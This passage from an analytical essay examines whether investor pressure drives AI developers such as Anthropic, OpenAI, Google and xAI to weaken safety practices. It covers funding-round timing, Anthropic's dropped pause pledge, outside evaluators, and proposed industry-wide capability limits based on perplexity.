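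Google published a model card late even though it depends little on outside money. This suggests that competition for customers, or carelessness about paperwork, is enough to delay a report, and that dependence on outside money is not the main reason developers hurry. But one late model card is weak evidence, and Google also has shareholders.

The most important policy change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It had held to that promise since 2023, whatever its competitors did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead" (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It kept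 a narrower promise to consider delays if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

This fits the definition of cutting a safety corner unusually well, because Anthropic weakened an existing precaution and named the pressure that made it do so. Kaplan's argument is serious, since a pledge that removes the most careful company from the frontier could leave the public worse off. But the pressure he described came from other developers, not investors.

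Funding rounds took place near most of these decisions:

| Decision | Nearest large fundraising |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests squeezed into a week, May 2024 | $6.6 billion for OpenAI, October 2024 |
| Short tests for o3 and the new clause, April 2025 | $40 billion for OpenAI, announced on March 31, 2025 |
| Late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | None needed |
| Late model card for Grok 4, July 2025 | $10 billion in debt and shares for xAI, about a week before |
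| Anthropic drops its pledge, February 2026 | $30 billion for Anthropic, twelve days before |

This timing proves very little, because Anthropic raised money about once every five months: in March and September 2025 and in February, May and November 2026. Almost any decision would fall within ten or eleven weeks of a funding round. In three of the five rows, the company had already secured its money, which doesn't fit the idea that it was hurrying to impress investors in that round. It could have been preparing for the next round, but that is true of any decision made between rounds.

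### Choices that cost time or money

Developers have also held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was very good at finding flaws in software and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. A limited release also suits a company that is short of computing power, and Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had underestimated how much it would need. Still, the restriction meant turning away paying customers for a while. Investors didn't punish the company for waiting, and seven weeks later they valued it at $965 billion. Some may have taken the announcement as proof that Anthropic was ahead.

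In July 2025, OpenAI voluntarily delayed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests, then released it in August. A year later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The later case is weaker evidence of OpenAI's own priorities, but it shows that parties other than investors can change a launch.

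Anthropic lost customers over its dispute with the Pentagon. Nolan recounts that the company refused to give the military blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic warned investors that the fight could lead other customers to delay or drop purchases. In the same month it gave up its pledge to pause, so its managers were willing to lose business over one principle while they abandoned another. Money partly explains the difference, because the Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, a small part of Anthropic's revenue, while an indefinite pause in training could have made the company fall behind other frontier developers.

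Two companies have given access to outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with four groups of evaluators, including METR, under agreements that let it remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Anthropic made its announcement eleven days before it published its prospectus, when an embarrassing finding could have been especially damaging. A company under pressure to hide bad news from new shareholders would have had an obvious reason to delay the announcement until after the sale.

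Investors don't always push AI developers to go faster, and sometimes want them to spend less. Meta's shares fell 11 percent in a day in October 2025 after the company said its AI costs would grow much faster the next year. Shareholders were in effect asking Meta to buy fewer computers, which usually means slower progress. But their motive was profit, so they might have been equally happy for Meta to save money on testing.

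### Calls to slow down together

Amodei and Altman both called for AI to advance more slowly in September 2026, but neither offered to slow down alone. Anthropic repeated this position in its prospectus, supporting industry-wide standards to keep AI research from outpacing safety and warning that such rules "would apply to us" and could slow its growth. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow its research only if everyone else did too.

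A profit-seeking company that expected a winner-take-most market would do this, even though it can look like hypocrisy. The developer in the earlier example has a 30 percent chance of winning. If it alone waited two months, its chance would fall to 20 percent. If every developer waited, its chance would stay at 30 percent and it would only receive its money later, which would reduce the money's value by about 1.6 percent at an interest rate of 10 percent a year.

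| What investors expect | Cost of waiting alone | Cost if everyone waits |
|---|---|---|
| Winner worth $5 trillion, loser $100 billion | $507bn | $25bn |
| First place worth $1.5 trillion, second $1.2 trillion | $50bn | $20bn |

A developer that waits alone loses ten times as much in the winner-take-most market as in the other, but if all developers wait together, the loss is about the same in both. A developer in the winner-take-most market could therefore sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to be the first to wait, so its support for the rule is weak evidence that it feels no pressure to race. A rule would also need a way to check that rivals comply. Competitors that agree among themselves to delay products may be breaking antitrust law, which is one reason to involve governments. The White House Accord does not limit how fast developers can move.

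Critics are less accepting of this reasoning. On November 18, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its decision to drop the pledge to pause. Those who signed included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By November 24 the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

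The central complaint accurately describes Anthropic's research plans, since the company told investors much the same thing. Whether that makes Anthropic unsafe depends on whether a careful leader improves its rivals' habits more than it speeds them up. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

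OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

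Any such limit needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words. More capable models tend to have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity that no developer's model could go below until the developer had met the safety conditions.

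Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In it, Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. Developers also improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This can make the model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, so they could keep racing while obeying the limit.

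That objection is sound regardless of who makes it, but each company also has a commercial reason to prefer a measure that restrains its rivals more than itself. Publishing the figures was useful because it lets outsiders compare the two companies on at least one scale. By early December neither company had said it would delay a model under the proposal.

Another objection is that common rules protect the companies already in the lead. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Lansing makes a similar case from the left. Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024 but endorsed a weaker one the next year, and Politico has reported that the company is quietly promoting its own federal bill. Lansing omits that in August 2024, after lawmakers had amended SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that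 the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The objection is strongest against rules with a high fixed cost. If audits cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a startup with $100 million in revenue would spend half. Lawmakers can avoid much of this disparity by exempting smaller companies. The California law that Anthropic endorsed reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

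By contrast, a limit on capability would make the leader stop at the limit while followers caught up, so the leader could lose the advantage that investors had paid for. An investor who bought Anthropic's shares in the hope that AI research would give it a permanent lead should dislike such a limit, and a company that wanted only to protect its position would propose audits instead. But a developer gives up nothing by backing a limit that its next few models wouldn't reach.
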